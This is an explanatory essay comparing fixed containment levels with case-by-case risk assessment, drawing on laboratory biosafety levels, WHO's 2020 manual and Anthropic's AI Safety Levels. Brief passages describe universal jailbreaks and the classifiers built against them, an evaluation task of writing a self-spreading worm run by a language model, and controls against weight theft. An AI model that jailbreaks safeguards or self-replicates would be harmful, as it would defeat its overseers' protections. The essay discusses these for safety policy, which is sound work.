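# Fixed containment levels or case-by-case risk assessment for frontier AI safeguards

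## Biosafety levels and the AI levels modelled on them

A containment level is a numbered category of hazardous work with a set package of controls that applies whatever the details of the case. The best-known example is in microbiology, where laboratories in the United States sort their work with infectious organisms into four biosafety levels. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish the manual behind those levels, which first appeared in 1984 and is now *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adapted the idea to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day.

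The alternative is case-by-case assessment, in which the person or organization responsible for an activity estimates how likely and how severe its harms are, then chooses controls to match. AI developers, and the governments that regulate them, have to choose one approach or combine the two. This section begins with laboratory biosafety levels, partly because Anthropic modelled its AI levels on them and partly because the laboratory system is less rigid than its numbered levels make it seem.

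### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Biosafety uses two scales, both running from 1 to 4. Risk groups rank organisms by how dangerous they are. Biosafety levels (BSLs) specify the practices, equipment and building features for laboratories that handle those organisms.

*Risk Groups*, a guide from ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department, gives NIH's definitions of the four risk groups. Group 1 agents are not associated with disease in healthy adults. Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and for which prevention or treatment is often available. Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease for which treatments may exist, and they pose a high risk to the individual but a low risk to the community. Group 4 agents are likely to cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually no treatment, and they pose a high risk to both.

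The ranking therefore depends on the state of medicine as well as on the microbe, and it can change. US officials at first placed SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, in Risk Group 3. According to Virginia Tech's *Updated Guidance Regarding Risk Group of SARS-CoV-2*, CDC later reviewed the virus's current characteristics and its effect on the population, and began recommending at least BSL-2 for work with it. NIH then moved the virus to Risk Group 2.

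Each biosafety level keeps the controls of the level below and adds more. The descriptions here follow ASPR's *Biosafety Level Requirements*, with example organisms from the manual's fifth edition, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*:

- **BSL-1** suits organisms not known to make healthy adults ill, such as *Bacillus subtilis*. Staff work at an open bench in coats, gloves and eye protection. The room needs a door and a sink.
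- **BSL-2** is for moderate hazards such as *Salmonella* and the hepatitis B virus. The laboratory restricts entry while work is going on, and it has self-closing doors, an eyewash and a means of decontaminating waste. Staff do anything likely to splash or create an aerosol inside a biosafety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that keeps airborne droplets away from the worker.
- **BSL-3** is for organisms that may travel through the air and cause potentially lethal infection, such as the tuberculosis bacterium.
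- **BSL-4** is for agents such as the Marburg virus, which threaten life, may spread by aerosol, and have no available vaccine or therapy. The laboratory occupies its own building or an isolated zone, with a dedicated air supply and exhaust. Staff handle the agent through a sealed cabinet or wear full-body suits with their own air, and in a suit laboratory they shower before they leave.

The step from BSL-2 to BSL-3 best shows what a package contains. The comparison below combines the fifth edition's itemised requirements with the *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories 6th Edition* (2021) by ABSA International, the professional association for biosafety.

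| | BSL-2 | What BSL-3 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Practices | Restricted access during work; open-bench work where splashes and aerosols are unlikely | Restricted access at all times; no open vessels on the bench; two layers of container for any live material that leaves the room |
| Safety equipment | Cabinet for procedures that may splash or create aerosols; coat, gloves, eye and face protection as needed | Cabinet or other physical containment for all handling of infectious material; solid-front gown or coverall; a second pair of gloves when appropriate; a respirator as needed |
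| Building | Self-closing doors; a sink; no specific ventilation requirement | Entry through two self-closing doors in series; a hands-free sink near the exit; sealed windows; ducted ventilation that draws air inward and does not recirculate it to other parts of the building |

Most of these additions deal with air, because BSL-3 organisms can infect people who breathe them in. The cabinet is the first barrier. If organisms escape it, the inward airflow keeps them in the room, and the paired doors separate the room from the corridor. A laboratory that had the doors but not the ventilation would lose much of the benefit, which is one reason to require the controls as a set.

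Nearly every entry specifies equipment to install or a practice to follow. CDC's airflow rule is partly an outcome-based requirement, which states the result and leaves the means open. It requires a design that keeps air from reversing direction when the system fails, but lets engineers decide how to achieve this. The difference seems minor in a laboratory but matters much more for containing an AI model.

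### How a laboratory gets its level

The biosafety level for work with an organism depends on more than its risk group. CDC says risk groups "correlate with but do not equate to biosafety levels". According to ASPR, the lead scientist, the institution's biosafety staff and its biosafety committee decide the level together, considering the organism, the planned procedures, and the available vaccines or treatments.

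HIV is the standard example of an organism whose risk group and biosafety level can differ. It belongs to Risk Group 3, yet ASPR notes that a project's risk assessment may correctly conclude that BSL-2 conditions are enough. The main hazards at BSL-2 are needle injuries, splashes and swallowing (see the table), and the second door and ducted air supply required at BSL-3 do little to prevent them. Conversely, a risk assessment may call for extra containment when a project uses a large volume or high concentration of an organism.

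CDC recommends a biosafety level in advance for organisms it knows well, and advises laboratories to generally follow it. The laboratory director may specify stricter or looser practices when there is information that the organism's virulence, its resistance to antibiotics or the availability of a vaccine differs significantly from the usual. CDC considers it unlikely that a risk assessment would justify departing from the recommended building features, and asks for a biosafety professional's independent judgement before anyone adds to them.

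Even biosafety levels, the model case of fixed levels, involve judgement. In the foreword to the current edition of its biosafety manual, CDC calls the manual advisory and gives its core principle as "protocol-driven risk assessment", meaning assessment of the specific experiment. Only the set of safeguards at each level is fixed.

The role of risk groups is still under discussion. In a draft biosafety policy, NIH's *Request for Comment* invited views on whether they are still a useful baseline, particularly for genetically modified agents. ABSA International (2026) urged NIH to keep them as "one element considered during the risk assessment process".

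### The AI Safety Levels of 2023

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) was a voluntary public commitment centred on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were "modeled loosely" on biosafety levels. It covered only catastrophic risks, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model, that would not have occurred otherwise.

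Each level described what a model could do and set out the measures such a model required. ASL-1 was for models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and it required no measures. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, including Claude 2, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were not reliable enough to give much more help than a search engine. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

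The measures came in two kinds. Security safeguards protect a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, against theft and tampering. The 2023 policy listed these under "containment measures", which the company had to have in place before training a model of the relevant level. Deployment safeguards, such as filters and usage monitoring, protect against harmful use of a model by customers or the company's own staff. The company had to have these in place before either group began using the model. A company that trains a dangerous model but never releases it still needs the security safeguards, because someone could steal the model and release it.

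A model reached ASL-3 if it crossed either of two capability thresholds, which are descriptions of abilities that call for stronger safeguards. The first was a substantial increase in the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already make possible. The second was an early ability to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic's test for the second required a model to pass at least half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, with one success in ten attempts counting as a pass. One sample task was to write a simple worm, run by a language model, that spreads to poorly defended machines.

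What ASL-3 then required included the following:

- **Security against theft.** Attackers without a state behind them should be unlikely to steal the weights, and states should be unable to do so without significant expense. An appendix listed measures toward this, among them access to weights only through managed interfaces and controls that need more than one person's approval.
- **Expert testing before deployment.** World-class specialists had to spend many dozens of hours on each topic trying to get seriously useful help with a catastrophic attack, and fail, with the model's safeguards switched on.
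- **Automated detection.** Classifiers, which are programs that sort text by type, had to watch for attempts at catastrophic misuse, and inputs and outputs had to stay on file for at least 30 days.

The 30-day rule resembles the hands-free sink because anyone with access can see whether the records are there. The other two requirements are largely outcome-based. "Unlikely to steal" is a judgement about attackers the company may never observe, and a failed attack by testers is evidence about their skill as well as about the model. The first AI package was therefore already looser than a BSL-3 specification, even though the two looked similar in a table.

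To know when a model was approaching the next level, Anthropic committed to test it every three months and after each fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. It meant to set the tests to trigger early, with a margin of about sixfold, so that a model could not become dangerous between two tests. If a test was triggered and the security safeguards were not ready, training had to pause. Anthropic (2026) later described these rules as if-then commitments, in which stricter safeguards apply if a model exceeds a certain capability.

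Biosafety ranks the organism and the laboratory separately, with a risk assessment between the two, but Anthropic used one number for both the model and its safeguards. In a footnote to its 2023 policy, the company explains that "ASL-3" primarily means a set of safety measures, but that it would also call a model with capabilities that merit those measures an "ASL-3 model". A model in the third danger class therefore gets the third set of measures automatically, with no equivalent of the committee that reviews an HIV project and approves BSL-2. Anthropic did take the particular use into account in one respect, by requiring each way of offering the model, such as letting customers retrain it, to pass its own expert testing. The company also allowed a model's level to fall if society's defences improved, much as SARS-CoV-2 changed risk groups, but not merely because competitors' models had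 become equally dangerous.

The other change is that the higher ASLs were written for systems that nobody had built, whereas BSL-4 covers viruses that people have already handled. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2023, when it wrote of "building the airplane while flying it".

### Three choices in every scheme

Anyone designing a scheme of this sort, for viruses or for AI models, has to make three choices that are easy to confuse. They must decide what fact or finding triggers stricter protection, what that protection consists of, and who can change the trigger or the protection, and by what procedure.

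Under a fully fixed level, the people who write the scheme decide in advance what triggers the level and which safeguards it requires. Staff then only have to establish whether a model meets the trigger. Under case-by-case assessment, the same staff or their reviewers judge whether a particular model in a particular use is dangerous enough to need more protection, and if so, what protection would be enough.

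Real schemes fall between fixed levels and case-by-case assessment. The American biosafety system fixes the safeguards at each level but lets local experts override the default for which level applies. A rule-maker could instead fix the test for when a developer must strengthen its safeguards and leave the choice of safeguards open.

The power to vary safeguards matters because even a detailed list of them gives little protection if the person it binds can easily waive it. In a laboratory, the director can adjust practices for a single project, and the biosafety committee reviews the risk assessment. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, changes needed approval from the board of directors after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who elect part of that board, and the company had to publish a change before acting on it. If staff concluded that a test had triggered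 too early, they had to write a new one and go through the same procedure before training could continue. The policy also envisaged loosening the safeguards substantially in an extreme emergency, in consultation with governments. Still, all of these decisions remained with the company whose models were at issue.

AI frameworks could keep fixed packages of safeguards, replace them with case-by-case judgement, or fix some safeguards and leave the rest to judgement. Biosafety and AI have both recently moved away from fixed packages. Under the World Health Organization's 2020 laboratory manual, laboratories choose their control measures by risk assessment, as ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2022) describes. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic recommends that the industry use arguments that make a strong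 case for safety "rather than AI Safety Levels".

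## The case for fixed levels

Much of the case for fixed levels is that they let people prepare before the specific work is known. Builders have to install sealed windows and ducted air during construction, when a laboratory's designers seldom know which experiments it will host ten years later. If the client asks for BSL-3, the architect knows from the start which doors and ventilation to draw. Case-by-case assessment helps the architect less, because the experiments may not have been chosen yet. Fixed levels also let staff train before the first sample arrives, and a scientist who has worked in one BSL-3 laboratory already knows much of the routine in the next.

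When the World Health Organization (WHO) rebuilt its laboratory biosafety manual around risk assessment, the European Biosafety Association (EBSA) asked whether the change was "a challenging shift from routines based on levels". The question appeared in *WHO LBM4*, a notice for a discussion with two of the manual's contributors. In a draft of the manual, WHO acknowledged that risk groups and biosafety levels (BSLs) may be "a logical starting point", though it blamed them for the mistaken belief that an organism's risk group determines the level of the laboratory. ABSA International still used the old levels to explain the new terms when it summarised the manual for its members. It described "heightened control measures" as the part covering BSL-2 and BSL-3 laboratories, and "maximum containment measures" as the part covering BSL-4.

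AI developers have a similar planning problem, since they have to start work on a safeguard before any model needs it. In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding descriptions of the safeguards its teams were building for ASL-3, including real-time classifiers on users' prompts and the model's answers. The first model to run under ASL-3 came seven months later.

### Promises made before the money is at stake

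Advocates of fixed levels for AI also wanted to make companies do work they might otherwise put off. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Participants in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that, under the if-then commitments he had described in earlier writing, the developer would also delay a model, if necessary, until its safeguards were ready.

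Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lists "forcing functions" first among the original goals. A company announces that it would be unsafe to train a model with a certain ability unless certain safeguards exist. Reaching the ability without the safeguards would then be embarrassing, so managers find the staff and budget to avoid it. Karnofsky stresses that this works without an ironclad promise, as long as the company would rather do the work than publicly fall short of its own standard.

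Anthropic gave up little revenue in 2023 by promising strong safeguards for a kind of model it had not built. Once such a model exists, every week of delay loses sales, and the people who judge whether the safeguards are good enough know it. Karnofsky says that people who want rigid commitments worry that vaguer policies "just leave more room for motivated reasoning", and he calls this fair as far as it goes. His concession is somewhat more persuasive because he led the rewriting that removed many of Anthropic's rigid commitments. He thinks such a commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing later, provided that the people who wrote it foresaw the future well enough to commit to the right thing.

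A fixed promise can also alert outsiders to risk. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that a pause under Anthropic's earlier policy would have been a credible signal that the company took the risks seriously. They don't think it would provoke the same reaction if the company published a report acknowledging unacceptable risk while defending the model's release. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would actually pause, which makes the loss of that signal smaller.

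Critics outside the companies want precise commitments so that they can compare one developer with another. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its 2023 policy with a more flexible version. The review *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* applied the "LeCun test" to the new policy, named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for doubting that AI poses a catastrophic risk. A policy passes if it would be enough for other developers simply to adopt it, whatever their views on safety. The reviewer thought the new security requirements were very far from passing because they named themes, while the old ones had made some specific commitments.

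One of the reviewer's complaints was about the word "routinely". The 2023 policy required tests every three months. Under the new policy, staff would "routinely" check whether six months had passed since the last full assessment, but the policy did not specify how often they would check. The reviewer said this made it harder to state in a comparison of companies that Anthropic had clearly committed to anything in particular. A fixed interval also makes it possible to detect small delays, which is part of why a list is easier to verify than a judgement. For example, Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.

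After an exchange with other readers, the reviewer gave up part of this position, agreeing that nobody yet knew which safeguards would prove most useful and that tying a company to particular ones would waste effort. The reviewer agreed that it would be better for a company to commit to a process and, in the strong version, to have outsiders audit it. This concession does not affect the complaint about the testing interval, since a company can fix how often it tests without knowing what it will eventually need to build.

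### Kaplow on rules and standards

Legal scholars have long debated a similar choice. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the standard economic treatment, Louis Kaplow says that a rule gets its content before people act and a standard gets it afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule. A ban on driving too fast for the conditions is a standard, because a court decides later what "too fast" meant on that road in that weather. A fixed containment level resembles the speed limit, and a requirement for adequate protection resembles the ban.

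Kaplow argues that rules usually cost more to create because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards usually cost more to use because each person has to work out what the standard requires, perhaps with paid advice, and whoever judges their conduct has to work it out again. A rule is therefore worth creating when many similar cases will come up, since its drafters work out the answer once and everyone else reuses it. If few cases will arise, the effort of settling them all in advance may be wasted.

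The comparison fits in one line. Let W be the cost of writing the requirement, A the cost of applying it to one case, and N the number of cases. A rule is cheaper overall when

W(rule) + N × A(rule) < W(standard) + N × A(standard)

If a standard costs more to apply than a rule, this is the same as

N > [W(rule) − W(standard)] ÷ [A(standard) − A(rule)]

The right-hand side is the break-even point, the number of cases above which the rule is worth making. All the figures in the table below are invented to show how the result can differ between the two fields.

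| Invented figures | 5,000 similar laboratories | Five AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | $20 million | $20 million |
| Writing the standard | $2 million | $2 million |
| Applying the rule to one case | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Applying the standard to one case | $20,000 | $2 million |
| **Total cost of the rule** | **$30 million** | **$21 million** |
| **Total cost of the standard** | **$102 million** | **$12 million** |
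| Break-even number of cases | 1,000 | 10 |

The rule saves $72 million across 5,000 laboratories, but the standard is $9 million cheaper for five developers because five cases are too few to recover the cost of writing a detailed rule. This holds even though each AI assessment in the example costs a hundred times as much as a laboratory's.

The AI result is fragile, though, because it depends on what counts as a case. If each of the five developers releases four models a year and every release needs its own assessment, there are 20 cases, and the rule costs $24 million while the standard costs $42 million. But if models change so much that the rule has to be rewritten halfway through the year, at full cost, the rule's total rises to $44 million and the standard is again cheaper, narrowly. Which one is cheaper therefore depends on how many similar cases arise before the rule goes out of date.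 CDC's requirement for two doors in series can serve for decades because air will go on carrying microbes in the same way, but nobody can say that a list of filters for language models will last as long.

The table also leaves out the cost of a bad fit. Kaplow discusses this as over- and underinclusiveness, meaning that a rule catches some harmless conduct and misses some harmful conduct. In the laboratory example, the rule's advantage of $14,400 per laboratory would disappear if the fixed package made the average laboratory spend more than that on equipment it did not need, and tailored controls avoided the waste. Ventilation systems are expensive, so this is a serious qualification. But Kaplow separates when a requirement gets its content from how detailed it is. A rule that fits badly because it is crude can sometimes be replaced by a more detailed one, with more levels or exceptions,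 though the new rule would cost more to write.

His other main argument is that people are more likely to obey the law when they can easily find out what it requires, so they tend to follow an existing rule more closely than a standard whose content is decided later. This favours fixed levels even when there are few cases, provided that one wrong guess could be disastrous. A saving of $9 million is trivial compared with the catastrophes that Anthropic's policy covers. The same argument counts against a wrong rule, because developers will follow that closely too.

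For AI, the theory therefore supports rules for matters that change little from model to model, such as how often to test or how long to keep records, and standards for safeguards that each new generation of models may make obsolete. It fits voluntary company policies imperfectly, because Kaplow writes about lawmakers, the people they govern and adjudicators, whereas Anthropic wrote its own levels, worked under them and judged whether it had met them. In that case, the benefit of easy adjudication goes largely to outsiders who want to check the company's conclusions.

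### The ASL-3 activation of May 2025

ASL-3 is the best evidence that a level can change what an AI company does. Anthropic activated it in May 2025 for a new model, Claude Opus 4, and released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under ASL-2.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established whether Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which was then the relevant threshold. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to such weapons, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers reported that its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tried. Under the policy, a model needed the stronger safeguards unless the company could determine that it was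 sufficiently far below the threshold. The paper adds that the policy also allowed a model to run under a higher standard than the company was sure it needed. Numbered levels help in this situation because a company in doubt can move up to the next level, which it has already prepared.

The deployment safeguards targeted universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past all of a model's defences. Anthropic's experts had told the company that most of the danger lay in long processes where an attacker would need help repeatedly, so a single leaked fact mattered much less than a method that kept working. The main defence was a set of language models used as classifiers, which read Claude Opus 4's inputs and outputs and blocked a narrow range of content, at first only on biological weapons. Anthropic trained the classifiers on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline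 and clearly acceptable requests.

The company supplemented the classifiers with slower monitoring that could study conversations afterwards and a procedure for retraining the classifiers within days or weeks of an attack. It also offered rewards for reporting universal jailbreaks and watched public forums and black markets where jailbreaks circulate. Customers with legitimate scientific work could get exemptions after vetting.

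Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Staff who needed the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expired automatically. Company computers would run only approved software. The most unusual control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because a model's weights make a very large file, stealing them under this limit would take a long time and be more likely to set off an alarm. These measures were meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. The scope excluded states that targeted Anthropic specifically and insiders with authorised access to the systems that process the weights.

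Anthropic says it developed its classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 deployment requirement, and it counts this among the policy's successes. Karnofsky goes further and believes the company would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the policy. He says researchers worked on the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure for them. Engineers then had to build the classifiers into the live product and keep their running costs low. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners who offered Claude on their own platforms ran the same filters. These people worked in different departments and had other priorities, but ASL-3 gave them a common goal, and an officer responsible for the policy met them regularly to coordinate the work.

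This is good evidence that ASL-3 led one company to act, though it comes from the company itself, which weakens it. We also can't observe what Anthropic would have done without a policy. Other developers have since built similar classifiers against biological weapons, which could mean that Anthropic's example spread or that developers would have built such filters anyway. Karnofsky is unsure whether resistance to these particular jailbreaks was worth the effort it took.

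Anthropic's case is weaker evidence for fixed packages. The deployment standard in force in May 2025 had seven criteria, none of which required classifiers by name. The company had to make "a compelling case" that it had mapped the threats, build several layers of defence, and show by trial attacks that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. In a footnote, it expressly declined to specify how many hours of attack were enough or what counted as a pass. In Kaplow's terms, this was mostly a standard rather than a rule. Anthropic had fixed in advance the trigger, the goal, and the rule that it could not release the model until it judged the goal met, and these were apparently enough to get the classifiers built.

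The security requirement anticipated that between 5% and 10% of employees would work on security. Anthropic reported 5.2%, and it is easy to see that this falls just within the range, but the figure is a poor measure of how hard the weights are to steal. Karnofsky's review of the security work is mixed. He says it built up the security team, but he worries that concentrating on the weights drew attention from duller improvements that would have protected the company more generally. Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 was supposed to stop sophisticated insiders, which made the level less useful for planning.

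ASL-4 is still largely undefined, but staff generally took it to mean protection against state-backed attacks. Karnofsky reports that the urgency of the ASL-3 effort disappeared when Anthropic began preparing for ASL-4. The goals were "daunting and abstract", and the options seemed to be long shots that would probably waste resources, or gradual improvements made in the hope that the level would not apply soon. He also thinks the company had no plausible way to meet such a goal in time without halting development or coming close to it. Supporters of fixed levels could say that Anthropic should have defined ASL-4 properly, but a more detailed definition would not have changed that. Fixed levels seem to create urgency only when people think they can meet them.

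### Revising levels that turn out to be wrong

Defenders of fixed levels argue that a level can be fixed for everyone who works under it and still be open to revision, as long as revisions follow a published procedure. They are responding to the objection that people write fixed levels when they know least. Critics say a list written in 2023 for the models of 2026 preserves the guesses of 2023, and staff then spend their time satisfying it.

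Biosafety shows that fixed levels can be revised. CDC and NIH have revised their biosafety manual five times, and SARS-CoV-2 moved down a risk group within the existing system. Anthropic has also revised its policy. It lengthened its testing interval from three months to six because the shorter interval pushed teams to run tests often when they could have been improving them, and it explained this publicly. Publishing its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research let readers point out that the wording was unclear, and the company rewrote it in April 2026.

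Fixed levels can be revised as knowledge improves, but each revision takes away some of their appeal. Anthropic published eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. Some changes were small, but at that pace a detailed rule has little time to justify the work of writing it, and people who plan around it may find that it has changed. Revision also weakens the commitment. On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic widened the group of insiders whom the security standard did not have to stop. A critic in the LessWrong discussion argued more generally that a company has not committed itself to anything "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Karnofsky answers that good policies should be hard to change for bad reasons, but that making every change hard would also protect bad policies.

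He is right about that, but someone has to tell the good reasons from the bad ones. In biosafety, that is mostly the job of agencies whose manual other institutions use, and they can draw on the experience of many laboratories. At Anthropic, the decision belonged to the company's own board. The reply therefore works well for biosafety but only partly for AI. Publishing each change has some value because outsiders can see it and complain, but it does little to prevent the change. An AI company could keep its commitments more binding by requiring an outside body to approve changes, or by applying looser requirements only to models it has not yet begun to train.

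## The case for case-by-case assessment: the WHO manual of 2020

The scientists who rewrote the World Health Organization's laboratory manual wanted more than easier revision of biosafety levels. WHO had published the manual since 1983, and many countries with little regulation of their own used it as their working standard. In 2018, with a new edition under way, Kazunobu Kojima, Makison Booth and colleagues proposed in *Risk-based reboot for global lab biosafety standards* that laboratories stop using risk groups and biosafety levels as their starting point. They were describing their own plans, since Kojima coordinated the new edition for WHO and his six co-authors are the six people WHO lists as its scientific contributors. WHO published it in 2020 as *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition*.

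### Two scales with the same numbers

Kojima and colleagues say that people came to treat risk groups and biosafety levels as a single scale, so any work with a Risk Group 3 organism went into a BSL-3 laboratory. A laboratory that chooses its safeguards by the organism's risk group has little reason to study what its staff will do, so many laboratories did not routinely assess their own risks. Their example is the Ebola virus, which laboratories have typically handled only in high containment, even though the procedures differ greatly in danger.

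The first edition of the manual appeared in the year that scientists invented the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which detects a pathogen by copying its genetic material. Conventional diagnosis relied on growing the pathogen, which multiplies the amount that could infect someone. PCR doesn't require that step, so a building designed for growing pathogens may give people who only run PCR tests protection they don't need.

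WHO's third edition encouraged local risk assessment in 2004, but Kojima and colleagues think this was not enough to break the habit. A clearer label was another option. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1965 scheme that ranked organisms from A to H and laboratories from 1 to 3, so nobody could mistake the two for a single scale. Going back to letters would have been much easier than rewriting the manual, but it would not have addressed the larger complaint, which was that laboratories needed to know which precautions their own procedures required.

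The objection applies more strongly to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, because the company's 2023 policy required safeguards to be set by a model's capability level, whereas in biosafety it was a mistake to assume that an agent's risk group determined its containment level.

### Money spent on buildings

Kojima and colleagues also object to the cost of high containment. They give no figures, but they identify central ventilation, complex waste disposal and automated building controls as expensive to install and keep running. Planners often neglect the running costs. Most laboratories in poorer countries cannot afford a building with these systems without long-term help from donors, and they may have no engineer nearby who can repair it. Many have tried to acquire one anyway because that was the global trend.

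The WHO manual also argues that too much containment can make a country less safe. A health service that spends its budget on one elaborate laboratory has less for the ordinary ones, which then become more vulnerable to accidents. Patients may also go without tests that a simpler laboratory could have run safely.

The manual's advice on biological safety cabinets is a small example of this reasoning. A Class I cabinet draws air inward to protect the worker. A Class II cabinet also protects the sample, but its airflow is more complicated and easily disturbed by poor placement or a change in the room's ventilation. WHO suggests that a Class I cabinet may be the more sustainable choice when the sample doesn't need much protection.

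Some evidence supports the claim that laboratories have been built faster than staff have been trained. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a count of 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries. Of the 34 African countries that reported having at least one, 32 lacked biosafety regulations, legislation or mandatory training requirements. But these figures also raise a problem for case-by-case assessment, which depends on people who know how to assess risk. A country that doesn't require biosafety training may have few such people, and might find it easier to copy a list of equipment than to acquire their expertise.

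### What the record of infections shows

The article's main evidence is a review of recent laboratory infections. Kojima and colleagues report that most came from human factors, such as misused protective equipment, ignored or inadequate risk assessments, missing written procedures and poorly trained staff, and that few came from engineering failures. They conclude that a laboratory is "only as good as its least competent worker". They say there is no evidence that complex containment facilities improve safety for routine diagnosis or for research without high concentrations or large volumes.

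Human error is also prominent in other sources. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a study of 309 cases from 2000 to 2021, in which procedural mistakes by staff accounted for 69.3%. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017) reports estimates from a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. In its scenarios, the chance that a person would respond wrongly to an exhaust fan's failure alarm was roughly 30 times the chance that the fan would fail. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 63 confirmed exposure incidents that year. The most common type involved needles and other sharp objects, and expensive ventilation does not prevent such incidents.

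These findings make a good case for training but a much weaker one against engineered containment. WHO repeats the claim about human factors in the manual, whose reference list shows that the review was a survey of BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories. These laboratories already had engineered containment, so the review counted only infections that the containment had failed to prevent.

Suppose staff in a BSL-3 laboratory make 100 mistakes that each release an organism into the air. Cabinets and ventilation stop 95 of these from infecting anyone, and the other five each make one person ill. An investigator would attribute all five infections to human error and none to equipment failure, yet without the equipment as many as 100 people might have fallen ill. To find out whether the equipment was necessary, researchers would have to compare similar work in laboratories with and without it. Kojima and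 colleagues cite no such comparison.

Counting incidents also gives a needle injury to one technician the same weight as an outbreak. Garbuglia and colleagues list several infrastructure failures with wide effects. An outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in Britain in 2007 followed a leak from a damaged wastewater pipe at a high-containment site, and in 2014 a vaccine plant in Belgium accidentally released wild poliovirus into wastewater. In 2019 a veterinary institute in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and *Brucella* bacteria spread through the air to the surrounding community. By the end of November 2020 the city's health commission had reported 10,528 cases. Garbuglia and colleagues class Lanzhou as an infrastructure failure, although using expired disinfectant is also a human mistake. Human error and engineering failure overlap as causes, since one purpose of the engineering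 is to limit the damage when people make mistakes.

The record is also incomplete. Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. In *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues could find reports of only 712 infected people worldwide between 2000 and 2024. Missing reports could bias the result in either direction, since journals may never publish a minor infection from a needle or a ventilation fault that infected nobody.

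The evidence shows that a good building is not enough, and it supports spending more on training. Whether a laboratory could safely do without the building depends on the work, and the manual's procedure is meant to help assess this.

### The five steps

WHO asks laboratories to go through five steps before starting work, and to repeat them when circumstances change.

Staff first gather information about the organism, the procedures, the volume and concentration of the material, their own competence, the state of the building, how often the power fails, and whether effective treatment is available locally. They also check whether the disease already circulates in the area, because people who have never been exposed to an organism are more likely to be susceptible to it. WHO distinguishes a hazard from a risk with the example of a vial of blood containing Ebola virus. The virus is always a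 hazard, but it poses no risk to the staff until they come into contact with the blood.

In the second step, staff evaluate the risk. They judge how likely an exposure or release is, and separately how severe the consequences would be. An organism that can infect people at a low dose makes an accident more serious without making it more likely. A high concentration does both. The two judgements combine as follows:

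| Consequence | Exposure or release unlikely | Possible | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severe** | Medium | High | Very high |
| **Moderate** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Negligible** | Very low | Low | Medium |

The result is the initial risk, which is the risk of the activity with no controls in place. The table is crude, and WHO calls it a simplified example that laboratories should combine with professional judgement. Staff then compare the initial risk with the acceptable risk, the highest level at which work may go ahead. WHO does not expect the acceptable risk to be zero, because the only way to remove all risk is to stop working, and the benefits of medical tests and research justify some risk.

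If the initial risk is too high, the third step is to plan a control strategy. The laboratory can eliminate the hazard by using an inactivated organism or a harmless substitute, or reduce it by using a smaller volume, a weakened strain or a safer procedure. It can also isolate the organism in a cabinet, protect staff with equipment or vaccines, and manage their behaviour with training and written instructions. This step can change the experiment itself, whereas a biosafety level mainly specifies how to contain it.

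The fourth step is to choose and implement specific controls. WHO wants evidence that each one works, from published studies or, failing that, from the laboratory's own tests. It also warns that controls can create new dangers, as when extra gloves make hands clumsier. Staff then estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the controls in place. If it is still above the acceptable level, they add more controls or abandon the work. Someone with the authority to accept the residual risk has to approve the decision.

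The last step is to review the assessment, usually once a year. An accident, a new member of staff, different equipment or new information about the organism should prompt an earlier review.

WHO illustrates the procedure with six activities. Unless the description says otherwise, the organism in each activity spreads through the air, can infect people at a low dose and responds to available treatment.

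| Activity | Initial risk | Example of controls | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCR on inactivated sputum | Very low | Core requirements | Very low |
| Microscopy of a sputum smear | Low | Core requirements | Very low |
| Culture on solid media to test antibiotics | Medium | Core requirements and respiratory protection | Low |
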